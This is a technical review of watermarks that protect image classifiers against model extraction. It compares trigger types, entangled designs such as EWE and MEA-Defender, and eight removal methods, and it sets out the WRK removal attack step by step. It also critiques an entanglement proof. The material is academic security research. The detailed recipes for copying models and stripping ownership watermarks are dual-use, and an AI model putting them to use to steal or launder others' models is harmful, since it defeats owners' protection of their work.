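$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} b_i b_j \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i b_i = p$$

Here *b<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the thief queries picture *i* and 0 if not. An exact solution would take too long, so the method builds a selection greedily, then improves it by repeatedly adding a random picture and dropping the one that contributes least to the total distance. The thief then asks the victim for hard labels on the chosen pictures and trains a classifier on top of the encoder.

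A CIFAR-10 model with a margin-based watermark had about 87% accuracy. A copy trained with 10,000 queries to it had 85% accuracy and a watermark success rate below 10%, while copies made by competing extraction attacks had a success rate of about 30%. Luan and colleagues also write that 500 queries are enough for 70% accuracy, but this depends on how the encoder is trained. Three training methods gave accuracies from 58.12% to 72.15% with 500 queries to the same victim. An encoder trained on CIFAR-10 images gave 83.15% accuracy and a success rate of 2.85% with the same number of queries.

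These copies keep a trace of the watermark. When all the queries came from ImageNet, the success rate stayed at around 8%, whereas unmarked models averaged 0.64%. An owner with only a few trigger samples could hardly use a signal this weak.

In the same study, Luan and colleagues found that watermarks survived plain retraining much better than SSLExtraction. In plain retraining, the thief queries the victim on the entire training set and trains a new network on the hard labels. After this attack, the margin-based watermark kept a success rate of 57.56% and the entangled MEA-Defender kept 45.40%, compared with 1.40% for unmarked models. Both results contradict the prediction that a copy behaves like an unmarked model.

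The choice of queries may explain part of this. Luan and colleagues write that making fewer queries reduces the thief's exposure to trigger samples, which makes sense only if the pool of possible queries can contain them. Margin-based triggers are ordinary pictures with wrong labels, so a thief who queried the owner's whole training set could include some by accident and receive the enforced labels. The argument that extraction loses the watermark would then fail, for a reason that has little to do with the watermark's strength. An owner could not count on this, since most thieves do not have the owner's training set.

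### What the answers can leak

In the two-input network, the victim's probabilities on domain data are identical to those of an unmarked network, but a real network is unlikely to match so exactly. Training on trigger samples changes weights that the network also uses for ordinary inputs, so its answers to those inputs shift slightly. Soft labels include these small changes in probability, while hard labels show a shift only if it changes the winning class. A thief who receives soft labels may therefore copy more of the watermark, and some defences try to increase the amount copied.

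Poursiami, Luan, Ngo and their colleagues all gave the thief only hard labels, which should favour removal. Lukas and colleagues retrained on the full probabilities, but their general finding about combined attacks does not isolate the effect of soft labels. The evidence that extraction erases watermarks is therefore weaker for services that return probabilities.

Hard labels can also leak the watermark through the victim's mistakes. Shafieinejad and colleagues found that a copy kept more of the watermark when the victim was less accurate. They point to the extra training examples that the logo watermark adds to the enforced class. A victim that has not learned the task well will tend to overuse that class on ordinary inputs. The thief's labels carry the same bias, so the copy becomes more likely to give the enforced label to a trigger sample, even though it has never seen the logo. This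 raises the watermark's success rate on the copy, but it is poor evidence of theft, since an unmarked model trained on unbalanced data might have the same bias.

### Triggers that survive

How much of the watermark survives extraction also depends on what the triggers look like. Ngo and colleagues gave 200 trigger samples the label "airplane" and embedded them in CIFAR-10 models. They compared four kinds of trigger: pictures with added noise, pictures with overlaid text, photographs of house numbers, and pictures altered with the fast gradient method. The models were ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-S, a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate to one another. Every victim labeled at least 99.5% of its triggers "airplane". The thief then trained a model of the same architecture on the victim's training images, using the victim's hard labels.

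They also varied how the owner trains the watermark into the model. In the table below, "Plain" is Adi and colleagues' method. The certified method averages over many slightly noisy versions of the weights, and adversarial parametric perturbation (APP) trains the model to keep its watermark when small changes to the weights would otherwise erase it. The ResNet column gives the range for these three methods and a fourth, ROWBACK. It leaves out the entangled method, which kept 65% to 69% on every trigger type except text.

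| Trigger samples | ResNet-18, four methods | ViT-S, plain | ViT-S, certified | ViT-S, APP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 0% | 4.5% | 30% | 47% |
| Overlaid text | 1.5–6.5% | 4% | 3% | 7.5% |
| House numbers | 18–42% | 27.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Fast gradient method | 12.5–26% | 26.5% | 38.5% | 73.5% |

The text watermark behaves as the argument predicts, because the image's true class is still visible under the word. The noise watermark behaves the same way on ResNet-18. House numbers do not resemble any CIFAR-10 class, so ordinary generalisation does not clearly favour one label, and even a weak influence from the victim could determine the copy's answer.

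The 96.5% for house numbers is hard to interpret, because Ngo and colleagues do not report how often an unmarked model calls these pictures airplanes. The pictures look alike and share one label, so an unmarked network could label most of them airplanes by chance. This possibility is more serious because the thief trains on the victim's hard labels for the victim's own training images. If the victim had learned those images perfectly, its labels would be the true ones, so the thief would be training on the same data as the builder of an unmarked model, and nothing could pass from victim to copy.

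However, chance is unlikely to explain all the figures. The triggers made with the fast gradient method started as pictures from all the classes, and there is no obvious reason for an unmarked network to call 73.5% of them airplanes. ViT-S was also less accurate than ResNet-18, at roughly 75% to 80% on test images against 85% to 88%, so its labels may have contained more mistakes for the copy to learn from. Some of the watermark probably transferred, but measuring how much would require testing a set of unmarked vision transformers.

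The claim that sample-level watermarks "fail" under extraction is therefore too broad. When the thief gets hard labels, the claim is well supported for patterns added to ordinary pictures and for remote triggers that each have a random label. Triggers from outside the domain that share one label often survive in part, and particular combinations of trigger, training method and architecture may survive almost intact. However, an owner who does not know how the thief will extract the model can't rely on the watermark surviving.

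Part of the disagreement is also about what counts as failure. Luan and colleagues follow a convention that treats a watermark as removed when its success rate is 30% or less. That threshold would be too high for MEA-Defender, because unmarked models match only 1.40% of its labels and a copy that matched 30% would be very suspicious. Jia and colleagues calculate that 30 queries are enough to claim ownership of a model with 95% confidence once its success rate exceeds 23%, even if unmarked models reach 10%.

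A high success rate can also be misleading, because unmarked models may score just as high. MAT, another watermark that Luan and colleagues tested, takes ambiguous pictures, such as one that a model rates almost equally likely to be a car or a truck, and labels them with the less likely class. After SSLExtraction, its success rate on CIFAR-10 was 44.49%, while unmarked models averaged 45.40%.

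## Watermarks that share features with the main task

An owner can help a watermark survive extraction by entangling it with the main task, training the network to process trigger samples with the same features it uses for domain data. The thief still never queries a trigger sample, but the network's answers to ordinary queries depend on weights that also carry the watermark.

Representation entanglement is the similarity between a network's representations of watermark samples and its representations of domain data. It depends on the trained network as well as the images, so it differs from closeness in input space. A handwritten digit with a small white square in the corner differs from the unmarked digit by a few pixels, but when Jia and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer of a network with an ordinary watermark, the marked digits formed their own cluster, away from the class whose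 label they carried. Conversely, an owner can train a CIFAR-10 network to represent photographs of house numbers much like images from one of its ten classes.

### Entangled Watermark Embedding

Jia and colleagues' design, EWE, pulls the two kinds of data together with the soft nearest neighbour loss. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, had used this loss to measure how far the classes mix inside a network. For *N* points *x<sub>i</sub>*, each with a group label *y<sub>i</sub>*, it is

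$$\mathrm{SNNL}(X,Y,T) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\ y_j=y_i} e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/T}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/T}}$$

Suppose we pick a random neighbour for each point, with near points much more likely to be picked than distant ones. The fraction is the probability that the neighbour comes from the point's own group. The loss is the average negative logarithm of that probability, so it is low when the groups lie apart and high when they mix. The temperature *T* sets how much distant points count.

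For example, if two watermark samples are at 0 and 1 on a line and two domain samples are at 3 and 4, the loss with *T* = 1 is about 0.02. If the watermark samples are instead at 0 and 3 and the domain samples at 1 and 4, every sample's nearest neighbour belongs to the other group and the loss rises to about 8.0.

An ordinary classifier needs to separate its classes only at the end. Frosst and colleagues found that in the last block of a CIFAR-10 network, entanglement rose during training in every layer except the final one. Rewarding entanglement raised average test accuracy slightly, from 89.71% to 89.90%. This gives some reason to expect that an owner can mix watermark samples with domain data in the hidden layers without losing much accuracy.

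To build an EWE watermark, the owner chooses a source class, from the task's own data or from another dataset, and a target class. Jia and colleagues recommend a target with a different meaning, so that an unmarked model would rarely choose it. (Lukas and colleagues describe the opposite choice, the two classes that the network represents most similarly.) The owner then proceeds as follows:

1. Place the trigger on the source pictures where the gradient of the soft nearest neighbour loss is largest.
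2. Optionally, adjust the marked pictures with the fast gradient method. Some steps make an unmarked model less likely to choose the target class, and others make entanglement easier.
3. Train on several ordinary batches with the usual cross-entropy loss.
4. Train on one mixed batch of watermark samples and real samples of the target class, all with the target label, using the loss below.
5. Adjust the temperatures, and repeat from step 3 until the loss settles or the training budget runs out.

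$$\mathcal{L} = H(Y, f(X)) - \kappa\sum_{l}\mathrm{SNNL}\left([X_w^{(l)}, X_{c_T}^{(l)}],\, Y',\, T^{(l)}\right)$$

*X<sub>w</sub><sup>(l)</sup>* and *X<sub>c<sub>T</sub></sub><sup>(l)</sup>* are the representations of the watermark and target-class samples at layer *l*, and *Y′* gives each sample's group. Because of the minus sign, training raises the soft nearest neighbour loss and so mixes the groups. Choosing a larger weight κ strengthens the watermark but risks lowering the model's accuracy.

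Jia and colleagues tested EWE against the same thief as the plain watermark, on the same six combinations of dataset and network. The success rates below again exclude what an unmarked model would score, and the last column compares EWE with a model that carries the plain watermark.

| Task and network | Victim's success rate | Copy's success rate | Accuracy lost by the victim (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
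| MNIST, convolutional | 99.90% | 65.68% | 0.12 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 87.83% | 58.10% | 0.17 |
| Speech Commands, recurrent | 96.49% | 41.65% | 0.61 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet | 94.24% | 24.63% | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 67.87% | 21.55% | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 25.74% | 18.74% | 0.41 |

The watermark success rate on the copies averaged 38.39%, against 5.77% for the plain watermark, and accuracy fell by 0.81 points on average. Even at a rate of 18.74%, an owner would need just under 100 queries to claim the copy with 95% confidence. But the rates varied widely between runs, by as much as 22 points for the speech model, and the three ResNets did worst. A ResNet adds each block's input directly to its output. Jia and colleagues argue that this makes entanglement harder, because a marked picture and a picture of the target class share few features for the network to merge.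 On CIFAR-10 the victim model itself barely learned the watermark.

A thief who knows the scheme can also reverse it by building likely watermark samples and lowering the soft nearest neighbour loss during extraction. On Fashion-MNIST, this cut the watermark's success rate on the copy from 48.81% to 6.34% when the thief guessed the source and target classes correctly, and to 22.82% when the guess was wrong. Ten classes give 90 possible source-target pairs, and the thief has no simple way to tell which guess was right.

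### Combining two ordinary classes

*MEA-Defender* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2024) builds trigger samples entirely from domain data. In its CIFAR-10 example, the owner crops a picture of a car, pastes it into a picture of an aeroplane and labels the result "bird". Blending the pixels or interleaving stripes also works. The owner keeps the two source classes, the combination method and the target label secret.

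Three losses shape the training. A utility loss keeps the model accurate on ordinary pictures. An evasion loss teaches it to label other mixtures of cars and aeroplanes as one of their true classes. Without that loss, the victim called 51.68% of such mixtures "bird", compared with 5.32% with it. The watermark loss has two parts, one that enforces "bird" and one that keeps the output for a trigger sample *x<sub>w</sub>* close to the outputs for its source classes:

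$$L_{com} = \mathrm{KL}\left(f(x_w), f(x_{s_i})\right) + \mathrm{KL}\left(f(x_w), f(x_{s_j})\right)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The two parts conflict because a trigger sample has to resemble cars and aeroplanes but still be classified as a bird. Lv and colleagues therefore use an algorithm that resets the weights of the losses during training.

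Their ablation separates the effect of entanglement from that of input closeness. A victim model trained with only the combined pictures and the "bird" label had a success rate of 80.80%, and its copy had 26.95%. Adding the term above raised the victim's rate to 100% and the copy's to 76.20%, although the trigger samples were equally close to domain data in both cases. Part of the copy's gain comes from the victim's higher rate, but the copy also kept about three quarters of that rate instead of one third.

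Across five tasks, copies of ordinary classifiers had an average success rate of 82.84%. The lowest was 59.20%, on a face-recognition task with 1,283 classes. When the copy's architecture differed from the victim's, the average on CIFAR-10 was 64.04%. In the same comparison, EWE's rate was 18.74% with a matching architecture and 3.37% with a different one.

These results require soft labels. Lv and colleagues report that the watermark does not survive when the thief gets only hard labels. A likely reason is that training gives ordinary cars and aeroplanes a little extra "bird" probability, which only soft labels pass on. Luan and colleagues did find 45.40% of the watermark in a hard-label copy, but their thief queried the victim on its whole training set.

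### The smallest similarity across the layers

Xiao and colleagues turn entanglement into a number. At each layer *l* they average the representations of the watermark samples into one vector, *h<sub>w</sub>*, and those of the domain data into another, *h*. They compute the cosine of the angle between the two and keep the smallest value over all layers:

$$\mathrm{RE} = \min_{l}\ \frac{\left|h_w^{(l)}\cdot h^{(l)}\right|}{\lVert h_w^{(l)}\rVert\ \lVert h^{(l)}\rVert}$$

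Suppose the averages at one layer are (4, 3) and (3, 4). Their dot product is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24 and each has length 5, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. If the averages at a later layer are (5, 0) and (3, 4), their cosine is 15/25 = 0.6, and the network's entanglement is 0.6. Doubling the length of any of these vectors does not change the cosine, because the formula divides by the lengths.

The smallest value is kept because a single layer where the two kinds of data have nothing in common might be enough to block the transfer. Xiao and colleagues support this with a theorem about a linear model, which multiplies its input by a matrix θ. A thief who estimates θ from queries in the standard way gets a copy whose every output is a weighted sum of the outputs the victim returned. If the watermark's output is at right angles to all of these, no weighted sum can equal it, so the copy cannot reproduce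 the watermark.

This is correct for linear models, provided the watermark's output isn't zero. It applies poorly to classifiers because the theorem concerns outputs, and a watermark's enforced label is usually a class that ordinary queries also return. The theorem also covers only exact right angles, so experiments are needed to determine whether more similarity means better transfer.

Xiao and colleagues measured entanglement for seven watermarks and backdoors on CIFAR-10 and extracted each model with ActiveThief, an attack that selects its queries by active learning. The triggers' success rate on the copies rose with entanglement and dropped sharply when entanglement fell below about 0.3. The kind of trigger mattered little, and even a simple sticker transferred well when its entanglement was high. They also varied the share of marked training images between 0.1% and 0.3% for the sticker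 and for Blend. They note that a lower share can increase entanglement, so an owner who adds more trigger samples may get a less durable watermark.

The threshold does not always hold. Before any tuning for entanglement, Xiao and colleagues' class-level watermark had an entanglement score of only 0.19, yet copies of the watermarked model still gave the enforced label to 57.33% of the watermark samples. They attribute such transfer at low entanglement to the use of real pictures as watermark samples.

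They also compared four watermarks under two extraction attacks, ActiveThief and MExMI, which relies more on domain samples. The success rates on CIFAR-10 were:

| Watermark | Unmarked model | Victim | Copy (MExMI) | Copy (ActiveThief) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWE | 17.53% | 99.88% | 99.65% | 99.32% |
| MEA-Defender | 0.96% | 96.50% | 99.20% | 99.14% |
| Blend | 1.53% | 99.85% | 42.96% | 39.44% |
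| Margin-based | 10.00% | 100.00% | 10.00% | 10.00% |

Guessing would give 10% for the margin-based watermark. EWE reached its 99% while lowering the victim's accuracy by 1.6 points, compared with 7.6 points for MEA-Defender. The entangled designs transferred less completely on ImageNette, where EWE copies reached about 60% and MEA-Defender copies about 70%. Blend did not transfer there.

*T2S* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports lower success rates for EWE on copied models than the 99% above, using the same type of CIFAR-10 model, ResNet-18. The watermark's success rate was 100% on the victim models, but it fell to 15.00% on copies trained on soft labels and 0.60% on copies trained on hard labels. On copies made with an attack that generates its own queries, it was 87.40%.

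The two teams evidently embedded different versions of EWE. Mei and colleagues' unmarked models never gave the enforced label to the trigger samples, whereas Xiao and colleagues' did so for more than one in six. Trigger samples that unmarked models already tend to give the enforced label are probably easier to carry over to a copy. The 99% is therefore best read as what EWE can reach with favourable trigger samples and queries.

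MEA-Defender's figures are uncertain too. Mei and colleagues left the watermark out of their comparison because the released code gave them lower success rates than most of those Lv and colleagues report. The original paper by Lv and colleagues also gives both 84.40% and 76.20% for copies with a single architecture. Mei and colleagues object that it gives both 84.40% and 71.05% for CIFAR-10 under identical conditions, but those two figures come from different architectures.

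### Why older removal methods should struggle

A thief who has extracted a copy of a model can still try to remove its watermark. Xiao and colleagues sort the existing removal methods into three families, following Zhang, Cheng and colleagues. *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, tested 12 defences against 14 backdoor attacks and found that defences often fail on certain attacks.

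Trigger reconstruction has difficulty detecting EWE. EWE marks only one source class, and its trigger samples already lie among those of the target class, so training need not bring the other classes closer to the target. On Fashion-MNIST, Neural Cleanse gave a model with a plain watermark an anomaly score of 8.84 and an EWE model 1.24, where a score above 2 counts as suspicious. On a copy of a MEA-Defender model, Neural Cleanse flagged "deer" and "dog" instead of "bird". Even a thief who finds the trigger must retrain the model to ignore it, which may damage features that the main task needs.

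Pruning deletes neurons that ordinary data rarely activate. This removes a watermark that has its own neurons, but entanglement makes ordinary data activate the same neurons as the watermark. When Jia and colleagues pruned their copies, the watermark's success rate dropped below 20% only after accuracy had fallen by more than 40 points. Fine-pruning, which retrains the remaining neurons, brought the rate down to around 20% after removing half of the neurons, without much loss of accuracy. However, the thief in that test retrained on labels from the watermarked victim model, which may have reinforced the watermark. A thief with correct labels might have removed more of it.

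Forgetting methods continue training the model on clean domain data to make the watermark fade. If the watermark and the main task share weights, this training should preserve those weights because the task still needs them. This is the weakest of the three arguments, since training can also change shared weights in ways that suit the task but damage the watermark.

### How eight removal methods fared

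Xiao and colleagues tested eight removal methods on CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse, I-BAU and BTI-DBF reconstruct triggers. CLP and fine-pruning both prune the model, with CLP targeting channels that react unusually strongly to changes in the input. The other three rely on forgetting. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the model and uses it to guide the original, SEAM trains on random labels before relearning the task, and FST resets the last layer and pushes it away from its old weights. The table gives the success rate that remained on victims and, after the slash, on extracted copies.

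| Method | EWE | MEA-Defender | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 99.88% / 99.65% | 96.50% / 99.20% | 99.95% / 39.44% |
| Neural Cleanse | no class flagged / 96.67% | 47.68% / 75.54% | 2.22% / 1.49% |
| I-BAU | 99.97% / 99.15% | 76.00% / 86.67% | 13.24% / 35.85% |
| BTI-DBF | 12.65% / 10.21% | 32.24% / 20.35% | 77.96% / 3.15% |
| CLP | 95.60% / 99.98% | 95.60% / 98.35% | 64.24% / 69.81% |
| Fine-pruning | 99.99% / 81.67% | 89.54% / 62.10% | 89.14% / 41.53% |
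| NAD | 99.98% / 99.58% | 74.62% / 97.40% | 76.43% / 20.75% |
| SEAM | 22.89% / 10.23% | 64.62% / 35.54% | 87.64% / 5.45% |
| FST | 23.55% / 5.31% | 6.78% / 5.20% | 57.51% / 14.15% |

The pruning results were consistent with the argument. Both entangled watermarks stayed above 60% in every case, and CLP also cut the accuracy of the copies to between 63% and 72%.

Some of the eight methods worked against entangled watermarks, although Xiao and colleagues write that they fail. BTI-DBF, SEAM and FST all reduced EWE on copies to below the 17.53% of an unmarked model, lowering accuracy by 2.1, 0.6 and 1.9 points. FST also reduced MEA-Defender to about 5% on copies and 7% on victims, and Xiao and colleagues later build FST's treatment of the last layer into their own attack. The results support a narrower claim, that no single method removed every watermark. A thief who didn't know which watermark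 the owner had used would have to try several methods without being able to measure whether any had worked.

The margin-based watermark was the easiest to remove. Six of the eight methods reduced it to 10% or less on victim models, and Xiao and colleagues link this to its low entanglement.

On ImageNette, EWE resisted all eight removal methods, and only FST brought it below 90%, to 69.14%. MEA-Defender dropped to between 14% and 37% under five of the eight. It was easier to remove than EWE, although it had transferred better to extracted copies on this dataset.

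### Testing the theory

Xiao and colleagues argue that entanglement explains survival under extraction and resistance to removal alike. Their second theorem links it to the neural tangent kernel, which measures how training on one input changes a network's output on another. Let φ(*x*) be the gradient of the output *F(x)* with respect to all the weights. The kernel is the product φ(*x*) · φ(*x′*). One small training step on a domain sample *x* with label *y*, using squared error and step size η, changes the output on a watermark sample *x<sub>w</sub>* by about

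$$\Delta F(x_w) \approx -\eta\,\left(F(x)-y\right)\,\phi(x_w)\cdot\phi(x)$$

Xiao and colleagues take from Zhang and colleagues the idea that a watermark resists removal better when these products are large across the two datasets. Their theorem is a lower bound for a multi-layer network with *N<sub>w</sub>* watermark samples and *N* domain samples:

$$\left\lVert \phi(X_w)\,\phi(X)^{\top}\right\rVert_2 \ \ge\ N_w N\cdot \mathrm{RE}$$

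The matrix on the left has one entry for each pair of a watermark sample and a domain sample, and its norm is the most by which it can stretch a vector. At every layer, the proof splits each gradient into the activations *h* that enter the layer and a backward signal δ, which measures how a change at that layer affects the final output. Each entry is then a sum over layers of (δ(*x<sub>w</sub>*) · δ(*x*)) × (*h*(*x<sub>w</sub>*) · *h*(*x*)). The proof gets from this sum to the bound in three steps that do not hold in general.

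One step replaces the norm of a sum with the sum of the norms. This is not valid for a lower bound, because terms can cancel and make the norm of the sum much smaller. For example, 3 and −3 add up to 0, but their absolute values add up to 6. Terms could cancel here because training on pictures of one class may raise the watermark's output while training on another class lowers it.

Another step assumes that the products of backward signals are positive semi-definite, which for single numbers means that they are never negative. This is true when a signal is multiplied by itself, but here the signals come from two different inputs. For example, a neuron may feed two neurons in the next layer, one of which raises the final output by 1 while the other lowers it by 1. If the watermark sample activates only the one that raises it and the domain sample only the one that lowers it, the first neuron's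 backward signals are +1 and −1, and their product is −1. Adding the +1 from the output layer gives a total of 0, but the proof requires at least 1.

The last step of the proof replaces the dot product of the activations with their cosine, which is the dot product divided by both vectors' lengths. The averages (0.5, 0) and (0.3, 0.4) have a cosine of 0.6 but a dot product of 0.15, so the substitution overstates the bound fourfold. For long vectors, it understates the bound, which is then loose but still valid.

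Another problem is that the inequality depends on dataset size. If the owner duplicates every sample in both datasets, the left side doubles and the right side quadruples, while the entanglement stays the same. Enough duplication therefore breaks the inequality whenever entanglement is above zero.

A weaker bound holds if the network has one hidden layer of neurons that apply max(0, *a*), a single output and no negative inputs, because none of the products is then negative. The right side of this bound must contain the square root of *N<sub>w</sub>N* and the lengths of the two average vectors. The ResNets in the experiments are very different from this network.

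Even a correct bound would not settle whether entanglement prevents forgetting. If φ(*x<sub>w</sub>*) · φ(*x*) is zero, a small step of fine-tuning on domain data does not change the watermark's output. If the product is large, fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken the watermark. Entanglement can plausibly make deliberate removal harder, because a change that destroys the watermark also tends to disturb ordinary answers. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) reports that earlier work identified gradients at right angles to those of the main task as a key characteristic of backdoors. Such gradients would explain how plain watermarks can survive fine-tuning and still disappear when a thief trains a new network.

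A watermark can be hard to remove from a stolen model file and still not carry over to an extracted copy. Xiao and colleagues' data include an example, the composite backdoor, whose triggers combine pictures of two classes. They excluded it from their extraction tests because it does not survive extraction. On the victim model, however, six of the eight removal methods left it above 90%, Neural Cleanse flagged nothing, and only FST removed it, leaving 3.80%.

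The measured correlation between entanglement and transfer does not depend on the faulty proof. An owner can use it to check a sample-level watermark before release with little compute: one with an entanglement score below 0.3 will probably not transfer to a copy. The evidence comes from seven designs, one dataset and one extraction attack. It covers only transfer, because Xiao and colleagues did not plot entanglement against the success rate left after removal.

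## Removing a watermark by disturbing decision boundaries

None of the eight earlier removal methods worked on every watermark, so Xiao and colleagues designed the Watermark Removal attacK (WRK), which a thief can use without knowing which watermark the model carries. WRK assumes that the owner altered an ordinary input and made the model give it a different label, which is true of most sample-level watermarks. The network must then have a decision boundary between the original input and the altered one. WRK retrains the stolen model to move such boundaries, then pushes the network to rearrange the features used by its last layer.

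The thief needs the stolen model's weights and a small set of correctly labelled data from the same domain. The CIFAR-10 tests used the same 5% of the training images as the earlier removal tests, and the ImageNette tests used 10% (about 950 images).

### Large perturbations, random labels

The first step is boundary perturbation, which Xiao and colleagues call boundary reshaping:

1. The thief draws a random subset of the domain data.
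2. The thief alters each of these images with the fast gradient method, using a much larger step ε than usual, and clips the result to valid pixel values.
3. Each altered image gets a label drawn at random from all K classes.
4. The thief fine-tunes the model on the altered images together with the whole set of unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

An earlier version of the attack appears in the first author's doctoral thesis, *A Study on Learning-based Model Extraction Attacks and Defense Methods* (Xiao, 2025). That version limits the altered images to 20% of the thief's domain data, or 500 images for CIFAR-10, to protect accuracy.

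Suppose a model has two inputs, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>. The true class is "left" if x<sub>1</sub> is negative and "right" if it is positive, and ordinary data have x<sub>2</sub> close to 0. The owner's trigger adds 2 to x<sub>2</sub>, so it moves the "left" source sample (−1, 0) to (−1, 2), which the owner labels "right". For negative x<sub>1</sub>, the trained model has to switch from "left" to "right" somewhere between x<sub>2</sub> = 0 and x<sub>2</sub> = 2, say at x<sub>2</sub> = 1.

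At (−1, 0), raising either input brings the model closer to answering "right", so the fast gradient method raises both. With ε = 1.5, the sample lands at (0.5, 1.5), above the boundary that the watermark created. A second sample, starting at (−2, 0), lands at (−0.5, 1.5), inside the region that the watermark changed from "left" to "right". About half of such samples get the label "left" and half "right", so the rule "high x<sub>2</sub> means right" no longer fits the training data. The unaltered samples still keep the true boundary at x<sub>1</sub> = 0 wherever x<sub>2</sub> is small, where all the ordinary data are.

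With ε = 0.3 and the true label, the first sample would move to (−0.7, 0.3) and keep the label "left". The model already predicts "left" there, so training on the sample would barely move the boundary at x<sub>2</sub> = 1.

The two-dimensional example favours the attack, because a large step up and to the right is almost certain to reach the trigger region. The fast gradient method changes all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by the same amount, while a 5-by-5-pixel square changes at most 75. The cosine of the angle between two such changes cannot exceed √(75/3,072), or about 0.16, so they are nearly perpendicular however large the step is. A watermark such as MEA-Defender, whose triggers join pictures of two classes, is also hard to reach, since a gradient step does not turn a photograph of a car into an image that is half car and half aeroplane. The ablation is therefore needed to test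 whether large perturbations disturb the right places in a real network.

### Adversarial training, unlearning and reconstruction

Adversarial training also fine-tunes a model on images altered by the fast gradient method, but it uses small alterations and true labels to make the model's answers stable. According to Xiao, a slightly altered image with its true label pushes the boundary away from itself, but only weakly because the model usually gives nearly the right answer already, whereas a strongly altered image with a random label pulls the boundary into the space between itself and the image it was made from.

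Adversarial training removed watermarks much less effectively than boundary perturbation in Xiao and colleagues' tests. On CIFAR-10 it left 81.44% of the MEA-Defender watermark and 85.02% of Blend. The results for EWE conflict: the paper's ablation gives 22.89%, its main text reports that the method never gets below 35%, and the thesis gives 36.23%. The 22.89% is probably a copying error, because the paper lists it with an accuracy of 90.49% and gives the same two figures for another method, SEAM. Adversarial training differs from boundary perturbation in both the size of the perturbation and the choice of label, so these comparisons don't separate the two effects.

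A more direct way to remove the watermark would be unlearning, in which the thief retrains the model to give different answers on the trigger samples, but only the owner has those samples. Trigger reconstruction tries to produce substitutes, and it fails when the reconstruction is poor. WRK needs no substitutes because it disturbs the decision boundaries in many places at once, most of which contain no watermark. SEAM also uses random labels, but it assigns them to ordinary images from the model's domain.

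### Pushing the last layer away from its old weights

WRK's second step comes from feature shift tuning (FST), one of the eight earlier methods. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) developed FST in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* after finding that ordinary fine-tuning removes some backdoors and not others. Retraining only the last layer cut the backdoor's success rate below 5% when an attacker had marked at least 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, but did nothing when the attacker had marked 1%.

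Plots of the representations suggest why. At 10% the marked images formed a separate cluster, which a new last layer could assign to other classes. At 1% they lay among the ordinary images of the target class, so any last layer that recognised the class also assigned the marked images to it. Such entanglement makes a watermark durable, and FST was designed to undo it.

Min and colleagues compared several ways of retraining on 1,000 images, 2% of the training set. The table shows the results for a Blend backdoor in 1% of the training data.

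| What the defender retrains | Accuracy | Backdoor success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.13% | 98.12% |
| Last layer only | 94.51% | 98.98% |
| Whole network | 92.97% | 82.36% |
| Whole network, starting from a random last layer | 93.88% | 61.23% |
| Everything except a random, frozen last layer | 92.03% | 8.50% |
| Whole network, with FST | 93.59% | 0.19% |

Freezing a random last layer forces the earlier layers to learn new features, which removes most of the backdoor but lowers accuracy by three points. FST is designed to have the same effect without freezing any layers. It replaces the last layer with a random one, then trains the whole network with an added penalty on the inner product between the new last-layer weights *w* and the old ones. The inner product is large when the two point the same way, so minimising it turns *w* away from the old direction. The earlier layers must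 then change their features for the network to keep classifying the domain data correctly.

Suppose the old weights for a class are (3, 4). New weights of (3, 4) give an inner product with the old weights of 25, (4, −3) gives 0 and (−3, −4) gives −25. Longer weights can lower the penalty further. For example, (−30, −40) gives −250, so training could lower the penalty without limit by lengthening the weights. Min and colleagues prevent this by rescaling *w* after every step to the length of the old weights. After ten passes over the 1,000 images, FST left an average success rate of 0.52% over 19 combinations of attack and marking rate on CIFAR-10. Average accuracy was 93.07%, one point below that of the untreated models.

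The full loss of WRK combines the two steps:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WRK}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\in\, D_d \cup D_p}\left[H(y, F_s(x))\right] + \alpha\,\langle \theta^{L}, \theta^{L}_{\mathrm{old}}\rangle$$

*F<sub>s</sub>* is the stolen model, *D<sub>d</sub>* is the thief's correctly labelled domain data, and *D<sub>p</sub>* is the set of perturbed images with random labels. The first term is ordinary classification loss. Minimizing it on *D<sub>d</sub>* preserves accuracy, while minimizing it on *D<sub>p</sub>* disturbs the decision boundaries. In the second term, *θ<sup>L</sup>* are the weights of the last layer, which the thief has reset, and *θ<sup>L</sup><sub>old</sub>* are that layer's weights when the model was stolen. The number α sets the strength of this penalty.

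Xiao and colleagues' published loss does not constrain the length of the new weights, and their pseudocode has no rescaling step. A short run with a small learning rate may keep the weights from growing much, but anyone rebuilding the attack from the paper would still have to decide whether to add the constraint.

### Results on stolen models and copies

The table gives the watermark success rate (WSR) and the accuracy before and after WRK. The copies come from the MExMI extraction attack.

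| Watermark | WSR before | WSR after | WSR of an unmarked model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Victim, CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
| EWE | 99.88% | 8.75% | 17.53% | 91.98% | 91.44% |
| MEA-Defender | 96.50% | 7.64% | 0.96% | 85.93% | 85.46% |
| Blend | 99.95% | 9.80% | 1.53% | 93.55% | 92.40% |
| Margin-based | 100.00% | 4.00% | 10.00% | 73.77% | 82.50% |
| **Copy, CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
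| EWE | 99.65% | 5.88% | 17.53% | 89.15% | 88.51% |
| MEA-Defender | 99.20% | 4.76% | 0.96% | 82.15% | 81.35% |
| Blend | 42.96% | 2.81% | 1.53% | 89.97% | 88.75% |
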